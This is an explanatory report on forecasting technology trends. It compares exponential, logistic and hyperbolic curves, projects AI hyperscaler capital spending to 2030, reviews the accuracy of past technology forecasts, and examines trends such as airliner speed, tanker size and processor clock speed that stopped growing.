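Damping is one way of bending a trend, and a forecaster can also choose a different curve from the start. A logistic curve, or S-curve, has a ceiling L, and its growth rate, unlike an exponential's, falls as the quantity N approaches it:

growth rate = r × (1 − N/L)

In hyperbolic growth the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

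Early data can rarely distinguish exponential from logistic growth. A logistic series at 5% of its ceiling is still growing at 95% of its initial rate, and ordinary noise hides the difference. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) notes that partial early data do not determine the parameters of adoption curves, and that the usual model needs sales figures that run long enough to show the peak in yearly adoption. By then about half of the growth is over, so the forecast is much less useful.

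People have also drawn opposite forecasts from the same historical data. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, which Modis had compiled from 13 sources. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used them as evidence that progress was accelerating towards a singularity. Modis fitted a logistic curve to the same milestones and found that it was almost exactly halfway to its ceiling in 1990, which implied that change would slow from then on. The data depended partly on judgment, because Modis had to assume how important each milestone was.

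The most famous hyperbolic forecast reached its date three weeks ago. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday* in the journal Science in 1960. They fitted estimates of the world's population over two thousand years with the equation:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. They argued that people cooperate to overcome natural limits, so a larger population can grow faster. The equation fit the data well, and its forecast was good for a long time. It gives 3.6 billion people in 1975, when there were about 4.1 billion, and 6.9 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion.

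The growth rate had departed from the equation much earlier. The equation required it to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000. Instead it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell to about 1.3% by 2000, because people were choosing to have fewer children. The slowdown didn't show in the totals at first because the population had grown faster than the equation predicted in the early decades. Growth is now below 1% a year, and about 8.3 billion people were alive on the day the equation predicted an infinite population. A forecaster who had plotted growth rates instead of totals could have seen the failure decades earlier.

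### Projecting hyperscaler capex to 2030

Epoch AI estimated the 70% annual growth in hyperscalers' capex by fitting an exponential curve to the 12 quarters from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. In logarithms, this is a drift of 0.133 a quarter (ln 1.7 ÷ 4). Twelve quarters contain 11 quarter-to-quarter changes, so m = 11.

A random-walk forecast should start from the latest observation, the $210 billion that Fitzgerald reported for the third quarter of 2026. That figure leaves out Oracle, so the dollar amounts below are somewhat low. Epoch AI's fit does not estimate volatility, so this example assumes K = 0.07 a quarter, which puts about two-thirds of quarterly increases between 6% and 22%. The ranges should contain the outcome 80% of the time if the model is right.

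| Quarter | Median forecast ($ billion) | 80% range, independent shocks | 80% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2027 | 410 | 310–530 | 290–570 |
| Q4 2028 | 690 | 470–1,020 | 410–1,160 |
| Q4 2029 | 1,180 | 710–1,960 | 590–2,330 |
| Q4 2030 | 2,000 | 1,060–3,770 | 860–4,670 |

The median forecast for all of 2030 is about $6.6 trillion, roughly a fifth of the current US economy. At the longest horizon, 17 quarters, future shocks contribute 17 to the formula and uncertainty about the drift contributes 26 (17² ÷ 11). More than half of the expected squared error therefore comes from estimating the drift from such a short history. Adding older quarters would reduce the calculated error, but they predate the AI boom and may have had a different drift.

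The width of the forecast range depends heavily on the assumed volatility. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between drift and volatility suggests a K of about 0.16 a quarter for a series changing this fast. With correlated shocks, the 80% range for the end of 2030 would then run from about $290 billion to $14 trillion a quarter, too wide to be of much use.

Fitting a different curve changes the forecast just as much. With a damping factor of 0.95 a quarter, the median for the end of 2030 drops from $2 trillion to about $910 billion, close to the bottom of the widest range in the table. A logistic curve with a ceiling of $2.1 trillion a quarter gives about $1.15 trillion. Over 12 quarters of 70% growth ending at $210 billion, that logistic curve would stay within 2% of the exponential one, so a forecaster could not tell from the data which to use. The error band covers noise around an exponential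 trend but not the possibility that the trend has a different shape.

### Costs and spending behave differently

The main weakness of the example is that it applies to spending a method that Farmer and Lafond validated on costs. A fall in cost seldom reverses for long, because it mostly reflects knowledge and equipment that an industry keeps. But a few boards of directors can reverse their spending decisions within a year. The hyperscalers may well cut back together, because they respond to the same news about AI and the same financial markets.

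Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. Their energy data show a sharp break in wind power's growth around 1988, and they noted that a forecast of nuclear power based on its growth up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic. They calculated that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if it kept growing at 42.5% a year, but they offered this as an illustration and gave no error estimate. In *Forecasting Technological Progress*, a later survey of this research, Lafond lists a study of how predictably technologies spread, which was still in progress.

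In the capex example, even with correlated shocks, the model gives a probability of only about 0.2% that quarterly capex at the end of 2030 will be no higher than it is now. That estimate is based on 11 quarterly changes, all during a boom, which provide no evidence about how booms end. The range in the table is a reasonable description of what might happen if the boom continues, but forecasters need other evidence to estimate the chance that it won't.

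## How accurate extrapolated technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked several large sets of old technology forecasts against what happened. Success rates range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success.

### Forecasts of future inventions

The best-known set of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, and a 4 or 5 a forecast that was plainly wrong. About 45 of the 100 passed, meaning their average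 rating was 2 or better.

Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, as Muehlhauser (2016) notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations separately, some of which they would have backed at odds of up to five to one. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, but adds that many of the forecasts were ambiguous and that nobody polled other experts in 1967 for comparison.

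About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with below about 50% in every other field. The panel gave high marks to the business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts to homes, and low marks to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the success in computing to a trend already under way in 1967, when capability was rising steadily and costs were falling. Cheaper machines let more people experiment, and the new applications they developed helped to sustain the trend. The economist John Kay adds that anyone who had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicine from 1966 would have expected far more than happened. Demand mattered too. Kay observes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them.

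Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar divide among 81 predictions for 2020 taken from works of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions, counting one as entirely true if someone, anywhere in the world, had tested a finished system, put it on sale or used it in the field. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensing, cyber and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

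*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a harder test, in which the forecaster also had to get the date right to within 30% of the forecast's horizon. That allows an error of 18 months for a forecast five years ahead and six years for one 20 years ahead. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead passed, but only 14% of longer ones did.

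Only two of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, the horizon and the forecasting method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related 2012 study by one of the same researchers, in which quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than expert opinion did. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, though Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data. Predicted events happened early about as often as late.

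The 76% and the 14% are compatible. A 1995 prediction that armies would have robotic scout vehicles by 2020 would be correct in Kott and Perconti's terms even if the vehicles appeared in 2005, but it would fail the timing test. The timing test is more relevant to compute forecasts, because hardly anyone doubts that the world will eventually have much more computing capacity, but people disagree about how much it will have by a given year.

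### Cost models against expert judgment

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They took some forecasts from earlier expert surveys and generated others with two trend models, Wright's law and Moore's law, as of various past years. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

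Both methods still underestimated progress, and their median cost forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary with comments from the researchers, warns against concluding that models beat experts in general. The forecasts looked ahead ten years at most. The costs of energy technologies also tend to move together, so the six technologies provided fewer than six independent tests.

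Extrapolating the long-run trend would also have underestimated how fast wind power costs fell. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs 50% lower than experts had expected in 2015. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of onshore wind capacity had recently cut costs by 35 to 46%, two to four times the historical effect.

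The experts were further off on batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices had fallen to about that level by 2024.

Experts seem to be more useful when researchers ask them about a technology's components rather than its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex and customised the components are. Researchers then use data on older technologies to convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost decline. In a check on three energy technologies, the method's cost ranges largely overlapped with actual costs.

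### Solar power

Official forecasters underestimated solar power for years. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. The agency's later outlooks repeatedly projected that annual installations would level off, but installations kept rising. These projections assumed that governments would do little beyond existing policy, so they were not strictly forecasts, but many readers treated them that way.

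A plain extrapolation would have done far better. Solar capacity grew from about 1.4 gigawatts in 2000 to 23 in 2009, or about 36% a year. At that rate, it would have reached 200 gigawatts in 2016, when the actual total was about 300, and 2,400 in 2024. But the result is sensitive to the rate chosen. At 42.5% a year, the rate in Farmer and Lafond's illustration, capacity would have reached 4,700 gigawatts in 2024, more than twice the actual total.

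Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that energy-economy models had generally underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their cost. In the projections they reviewed for 2010 to 2020, the cost of solar power fell by 2.6% a year on average, and never by more than 6% a year. It actually fell by about 15% a year. According to *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), many modellers still seem too cautious, particularly about solar power and batteries.

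### The many ends of Moore's law

Peter Lee of Microsoft Research once joked that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. In the 1980s many engineers doubted that light could be used to print circuit features much smaller than a micrometre, but manufacturers later did so routinely. Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said in 2015 that each doubling was taking closer to two and a half years than two. In 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead.

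The number of transistors on the largest processors has nevertheless stayed close to the trend. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971 and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024, an average of one doubling every two years. Part of this growth came from making processors bigger, and Blackwell is two large chips joined together. Transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years between Intel's 1971 chip and Nvidia's H100 of 2022.

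Growth in other measures slowed sharply. Clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s, because shrinking a transistor no longer cut its power use in proportion. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson estimate that single-core processor performance grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% for some years afterward.

A prediction in 2003 that ordinary programs would soon stop getting much faster each year would have been right, even though transistor counts kept growing. AI developers avoided most of the slowdown because their calculations can run in parallel on many simple processing units, and the price-performance of their chips has kept rising quickly.

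### Recent forecasts of AI spending

Forecasts of a fall in AI spending have done badly so far. *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* (Jander, April 2025) reported the research firm Futuriom's case for a drop of 20 to 30% in 2026. Capex at Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft was about to exceed 22% of revenue, up from 11 to 16% in the previous four years, and Futuriom expected the ratio to fall back towards its average. Instead, TrendForce expects the nine cloud companies it tracks, including these five, to more than double their capex. Futuriom wrongly assumed that the ratio had a normal level. Companies have no reason to return to an old ratio while they expect new data centres to pay for themselves.

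Wall Street analysts greatly underestimated how fast hyperscaler capex would grow in 2024 and 2025. The consensus at the start of each year implied growth of about 20%, but capex grew more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Forecasts for 2026 also started too low, with the consensus rising from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), which uses figures from Reuters.

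Even the companies underestimated their spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave in January totaled a little over $640 billion, about $90 billion less than the middle of their October range. Assuming that 2025's 70% growth would repeat gives about $790 billion for TrendForce's nine companies. That is 17% below TrendForce's latest estimate of $957 billion, but closer than the analysts' forecasts. Rising memory prices account for some of the spending above forecast.

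Analysts have since raised their forecasts for 2027 as well. iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* reports that the estimate for Alphabet alone has climbed from $82 billion to $301 billion. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* says TrendForce now expects growth of 60% across the nine companies it tracks, up from 50%. After such large revisions, past underestimates are weaker evidence that the next forecast will be too low.

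A few signs now point the other way. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower had projected $7 trillion of data-centre spending by 2030, but now thinks it may be $3 to $4 trillion, or $0.75 to $1 trillion a year over four years (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). The nine companies' capex in 2026 is already near the top of that range, so Link's lower forecast would allow little growth, though it may cover different buyers. Microsoft's third-quarter capex was also lower than analysts had predicted (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The company attributed this to the same late deliveries that lowered its plans for the year, not to weak demand.

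### Scored forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have also underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

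Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The AI questions were few and their outcomes were related, so a single unexpected acceleration could explain most of the errors.

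A later panel may have repeated the mistake. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). An event with a 60% chance can happen early, but the median expert evidently thought this one might well take more than a decade.

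All of this is only indirect evidence about compute, because better methods could keep capability ahead of expectations while chip sales slowed down.

### Weaknesses in the record

Famous trends are a biased sample, because a trend usually becomes famous by lasting. Few people would know Moore's observation today if it had failed in 1970. Careful research can have the same bias. Farmer and Lafond's test, for example, left out technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. Solar power and Moore's law are also cases in which the doubters were wrong, and a list that began with Concorde would favour the doubters. Kahn and Wiener's list is fairer in this respect because they wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes, and more than half of its forecasts failed.

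Scores also depend on who does the scoring. The futurist Andy Hines reports in the blog Hinesight that forecasts by Hines and several colleagues were about 67% accurate, and that Ray Kurzweil rated his own 78% accurate. Albright's independent panel scored Kahn and Wiener's forecasts much lower, although those forecasts were different and may have been harder to get right.

Vague wording makes any score less reliable. Albright's judges disagreed most about forecasts such as new ways of keeping fit, which could mean almost anything. Kott and Perconti left out the vaguest predictions and removed qualifications like "if sufficient progress is made" from the others. They did not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to predict, so their score of 0.76 is weak evidence of how well those works prepared readers for 2020.

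Forecasts of cost, performance and adoption also go wrong in different ways. Costs are the easiest to extrapolate. Performance can stall on one measure and keep improving on another, as it did with processors. Adoption depends on many separate decisions by buyers and governments. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) notes that the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars is particularly hard to project because it depends on non-technical conditions that differ between countries. Purchases of AI chips resemble adoption more than cost, so the good record of cost models is only partly relevant to them.

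### A starting probability for computing

None of these studies measured how often a growth rate persists, so setting a starting probability that compute growth will continue involves some judgment. Growth counts as continuing here if the amount of AI computing capacity sold per year at least doubles annually on average, compared with recent growth of 2.5 times a year.

One simple rule uses only the age of the trend. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life, a trend that has lasted n years will last at least k more with probability:

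n ÷ (n + k)

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published this argument in 1993. The boom in AI chips began in early 2023, so n is about 4. The improvement in computing that Moore described has lasted about 60 years.

| Further years | Trend 4 years old | Trend 60 years old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% |
| 5 | 44% | 92% |
| 10 | 29% | 86% |

The second column of probabilities is too high for any single measure of price-performance, given what happened to processor cores after 2003. The first column is a better guide to chip sales, which have depended mostly on spending, but it is far from infallible. In 2018 the rule would have given OpenAI's five-and-a-half-year-old trend in training compute a 73% chance of lasting two more years, but GPT-3 fell well below the trend line in 2020.

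The ten-year figure for chip sales is also too high, because the rule leaves out how much buyers would have to spend. Ten annual doublings multiply capacity sold by about 1,000, so spending on chips would have to rise 19-fold if price-performance kept improving 49% a year, and 74-fold if it improved 30% a year. A reasonable starting probability that the trend continues is therefore about 80% for one year, 45% for five years and 15% for ten. The last two are close to the success rates that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts up to ten years ahead and for longer ones, though this is partly a coincidence, because they tested predicted dates rather than growth rates.

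## Trends that stopped because more was not worth paying for

Many technological trends have ended while engineers still knew how to continue them, because buyers decided the next step was not worth its price. Such endings are hard to predict from a chart of past growth. The speed of airliners and the size of oil tankers once rose about as steadily as chip sales do now.

### Speed curves

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the history of air speed records and extended the curve, including its accelerating growth. Its officers predicted that vehicles would reach orbital speed in late 1957, and the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gives speeds of 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. Had speeds kept growing at the average rate for that period, 6.5% a year, vehicles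 would have reached orbital speed in about 2003.

The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine went further with the same curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He noted that it bent upwards even on logarithmic paper, and predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982" for crewed vehicles. He had no idea how anyone would achieve this, and concluded that a scientific breakthrough must be close. Another of his curves projected that by 1981 each person would control as much energy as the sun produces.

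Stine knew that each kind of vehicle had levelled off at its own practical limit. The overall curve kept rising only because a faster kind had always followed. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres defended a general version of this method, in which a forecaster draws an "envelope curve" over the tops of the S-curves of successive technologies. Forecasters who use it assume that a replacement technology will arrive on time and that somebody will want it. In *Turning point* (Ayres, 2006), he still considered past growth the best argument for future growth, but he no longer assumed that exponential economic growth would last until 2100.

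The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour in 1969, and no crew has gone appreciably faster since. Airliner speeds levelled off earlier. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1980 report to the US Congress, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, lists typical cruising speeds of 115 miles an hour in 1926, 525 in 1958 and 575 in 1970. Growth from 1926 to 1958 averaged 4.9% a year. At that rate, airliners would now cruise at about 13,000 miles an hour, but they still cruise at roughly their 1970 speed.

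### Concorde

Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, was supposed to continue the trend. According to a history from San José State University, a British committee's 1959 report claimed there would be a market for 500 long-range supersonic airliners by 1970, a figure officials apparently made up. Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, traced the later estimates through Cabinet papers. In early November 1962, ministers read that airlines might buy more than 400 supersonic airliners by 1975, of which "substantially less than 170" would be Anglo-French. Within three weeks, the aviation minister gave them a figure of at least 150 to 170.

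Expectations then rose further. Aviation Week's *Concorde Prototypes In Production (1967)* (2015) reports that industry officials projected sales of 350 by 1980, or up to 40% fewer if governments barred supersonic flight over land. In the United States, studies for the Federal Aviation Administration raised the forecast for a rival American aircraft from 25–125 to more than 800. Congress cancelled that project in 1971.

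*Concorde History* counts 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, of which 14 entered airline service. British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, took seven each. Owen describes the aircraft as effectively gifts, because the two governments bore the cost.

An aircraft that flies twice as fast can carry about twice as many passengers a day, so the airline gets more from its aircraft and crew. But the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that even an improved supersonic airliner would burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile as a conventional jet. Half of Concorde's take-off weight was fuel and only 6% was payload. With about 90 seats, it produced 117,000 seat-miles an hour, half as many as a 405-seat Boeing 747. Airlines had found that they could move more people with bigger aircraft, and at a lower cost per seat.

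Noise limited the routes on which Concorde could make money. Boeing concluded from public reaction to sonic-boom tests that its own supersonic airliner would have to fly below the speed of sound over land, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates. *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond 2016) explains that the US government banned civil supersonic flight over the country in 1973. Oil prices rose about fourfold that winter, while airlines were struggling to fill their large new jets and cutting fares. *Flying Blind* (strategy+business) argues that passengers had come to care more about price than speed by the time Concorde entered service in 1976.

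A small group of passengers still paid for speed. Concorde's North Atlantic flights ran about 70% full in the late 1970s, at up to three times the average economy fare, and the aircraft stayed in service until 2003. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment thought a better supersonic design could sell about 400 aircraft between 1990 and 2010 if manufacturers solved the cost and noise problems, but no manufacturer built such an aircraft.

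The main difficulty with faster airliners was that each doubling of speed saved only half as much time as the one before, which forecasters could have worked out in the 1950s. An Atlantic crossing of 3,450 miles takes 11.5 hours at 300 miles an hour, the speed of a late propeller airliner. Doubling the speed saves 5.75 hours, doubling it again saves 2.9, and a third doubling saves 1.4. One study of passengers' choices found that business travellers would pay about 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flight, and other travellers 1.3 times. At those rates, the second doubling was worth about 7.5 hours' pay to a business traveller and the third only 3.7, while each doubling was harder to engineer than the last.

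Officials also had direct warnings. Studies by the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute in 1963 found no direct economic justification for the American aircraft. In Britain, a Treasury minister worried in 1962 that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline would put their own money into Concorde. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 delivery positions, which the head of the British manufacturer called "phoney orders". The project was in trouble even without the oil shock, whose date no one could have foreseen.

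A forecaster who relied on the record might still have dismissed these warnings. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, observed that engineers forecasting aircraft speed and size had repeatedly expected progress to level off, and had been wrong. This was a fair summary of the record up to then, but airliner speeds had already stopped rising.

### The million-ton tanker

During the Second World War, a tanker of 16,000 deadweight tons (the weight of cargo, fuel and supplies a ship can carry) counted as a supertanker, according to Time magazine. The largest tankers passed 100,000 tons in about 1959 and 475,000 in 1973, growing roughly 12% a year. MarineLink's *Bigger, Bigger . . . Bigger* (1974), a conference speech, predicted that the largest would approach a million tons by 1980, which is almost exactly what seven more years of 12% growth would give.

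Shipbuilders were preparing for million-ton ships. Harland and Wolff's new dock in Belfast could hold one, as Marine Engineering/Log's *H&W Building Dock in Belfast Will Be Worlds Biggest* (1969) reported. *Funding for 1 M DWT Tanker* describes a Japanese design 510 metres long. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian body that sets technical standards for ships, considered the idea feasible, according to Shipping Today & Yesterday. *The Million Ton Carrier* (1974), the summary of the Super Ocean Carrier Conference held that January, suggested that 400 to 600 "of these behemoths" might be operating by the end of the next decade.

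Oil tankers had nearly stopped growing by 1977, when the *Esso Atlantic* was built at 508,731 tons. The largest ever, *Seawise Giant*, reached about 565,000 tons. Marine Insight's *5 biggest oil tankers which are now scrapped* notes that three of the five largest lasted less than a decade. After the oil price jumped in 1973, customers burned less oil, and new fields in Alaska and the North Sea shortened some voyages. According to MarineLink, about 650 very large tankers were built in the preceding boom and two-thirds of them became unwanted, a glut like those that followed booms in railways and optical fibre. Fesharaki and Isaak, in *Oil Transport*, describe owners turning to smaller ships.

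Oil shipments eventually recovered, but tankers did not start getting bigger again. World oil demand is now almost double its 1973 level, as Argus Media (2024) noted, yet the largest tankers built this century carry only about 440,000 tons. Owners meet the extra demand with more ships rather than larger ones, since smaller ships can use more ports and are easier to fill.

A careful forecaster could have noticed in the 1960s that increases in tanker size were bringing smaller savings. Time reported that a 150,000-ton tanker cost $80 a ton to build, compared with a little over $85 for a ship half its size, so doubling the size cut the building cost per ton by only about 6%. Larger ships also saved on crew and fuel. The case for giant tankers also depended on the closure of the Suez Canal in 1967, which sent tankers around Africa and freed designers from the canal's size limits. The closure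 was obviously reversible, and Egypt reopened the canal in 1975.

The speech predicting a million-ton ship came during the Arab oil embargo, and the speaker knew that oil prices had soared. He was reassured that owners had kept ordering ships in November and December 1973. But those orders reflected what buyers expected a few weeks into the crisis, so they were poor evidence of demand years later, when the ships would be delivered.

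Container ships have economies of scale and kept getting larger, so economies of scale alone can't explain why size stopped growing in other cases. The largest container ships carried 2,400 standard containers in 1972, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *The Largest Available Containership, 1970-2024 (in TEUs)*, and the largest now carry about ten times as many. Shipping lines could fill them because trade in manufactured goods kept growing.

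### Larger silicon wafers

Factories make many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. A wider wafer spreads the cost of some manufacturing steps over more chips. In a 1975 speech, Gordon Moore extrapolated the growth in wafer diameter to nearly two metres by 2000. According to The Technium, he did this to show how ridiculous such extrapolation could be. Manufacturers reached 300 millimetres in about 2001.

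The industry next planned a much more modest step. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest chipmakers, agreed to aim for pilot production on 450-millimetre wafers by 2012. Companies built prototype equipment, and several chipmakers formed a joint development programme in Albany, New York. ASML, the main supplier of circuit-printing machines, suspended its work on the new size in 2013. The Albany programme ended a few years later, and no one had built a commercial factory for the larger wafers.

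A 450-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, but the cost of a chip doesn't fall by the same factor. Some machines treat the whole wafer at once, while printing machines expose it one small patch at a time, so their work grows with area. If each kind of step made up half the cost of a chip, the larger wafer would reduce that cost to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.25, or 72% of its former level, a saving of 28% before counting more expensive equipment. If printing made up three-quarters of the cost, the saving would be only 14%. Printing's share of the cost was rising as circuits shrank, so the likely saving was falling while the industry prepared for the change.

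Equipment makers would also have to spend billions of dollars developing the new machines, and customers would need fewer of them because each one processed more silicon. Only a handful of chipmakers were large enough to buy the machines. SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, argued publicly in 2008, before most of the spending began, that the transition offered a low return for a high risk.

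Chip production kept growing without larger wafers. By SEMI's count, manufacturers shipped about 8.7 billion square inches of silicon in 2007 and 14.7 billion in 2022, and nearly all the growth came from additional 300-millimetre wafers.

### Storage on music players

The roboticist Rodney Brooks used Apple's iPod as an example of a failed extrapolation in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. About $400 bought an iPod with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Ten more annual doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The iPhone with the most storage that year had 256 gigabytes and cost far more than $400.

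Brooks argues that customers had enough storage. By Apple's estimate, 160 gigabytes held 40,000 songs, or more than three months of continuous music, and few people owned that many. At 160,000 gigabytes the device would have held about 40 million songs, roughly the entire catalogue of a streaming service in 2017. By then subscribers could play those songs without storing them, which also removed much of the reason to own a music player with so much storage.

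The comparison is not quite fair, because the large iPods used small hard disks and iPhones use flash memory, which costs more per gigabyte. Storage on portable devices also started growing again, because customers who had enough for their music began filling their phones with photographs and video. By 2025 Apple was selling an iPhone with about 2,000 gigabytes, 12.5 times the capacity of the 2007 iPod. That is growth of 15% a year, compared with roughly 75% a year in Brooks's series.

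The Technium describes a similar pattern in digital cameras, whose buyers lost interest in more pixels once pictures were sharp enough and began to care about speed and performance in low light.

### Processor clock speed

Clock speed is a different case because customers would gladly have bought more of it. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor completes each second, and for decades raising it was the easiest way to make software run faster. The semiconductor industry's official 2001 roadmap projected nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but ordinary desktop processors ran at about 4 gigahertz that year. Intel had cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004.

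Heat was the reason. The power a chip uses for switching is approximately:

power = switched capacitance × voltage² × frequency

For years, each smaller generation of transistors needed a lower voltage, so engineers could raise the frequency without overheating the chip. In the early 2000s they could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors would have leaked too much current. Raising the frequency also generally requires a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, power grows with the cube of frequency, so doubling the frequency takes eight times the power.

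The same relationship favours parallel chips. A processor core at half speed would use an eighth of the power, so eight such cores could do four times the work of one fast core for the same power, if the task divides evenly among them. Real chips gain less, and many ordinary programs are harder to divide than AI calculations.

Engineers foresaw this limit. Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned at a conference in 2001 that, if the trend continued, chips would within about five years give off as much heat per square centimetre as a nuclear reactor. A forecaster could have rejected the 29-gigahertz projection by calculating the power it implied. It would have been harder to foresee how useful parallel chips would become, because their main buyers at the time were people who played video games.

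### What stopped each trend

The cases differ in what ended the growth and in whether a broader measure of output continued to rise.

| Trend | Main cause of the stop | What happened to the broader measure |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | Cost, including fuel and the routes lost to noise rules | Air travel kept growing, in larger aircraft |
| Tanker size | Loss of the use, as less oil needed long voyages | The tanker fleet shrank for years, then recovered |
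| Wafer diameter | Development cost that suppliers could not recover | Total silicon output kept growing |
| Music-player storage | Satiation, followed by streaming | Storage in phones grew for other uses |
| Processor clock speed | Physics, through heat | Computing performance grew through parallel chips |

These categories overlap. Enthusiasts have run processors above 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, so even the heat limit depends partly on what buyers will pay. Cost and satiation also overlap, because customers stop buying when the next improvement costs more than it is worth to them.

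In most of these cases, the size or speed of a single unit stopped growing while the total kept rising. They are therefore more relevant to the size of the largest training run than to the world's stock of AI chips, because the largest run can level off while developers keep adding chips.

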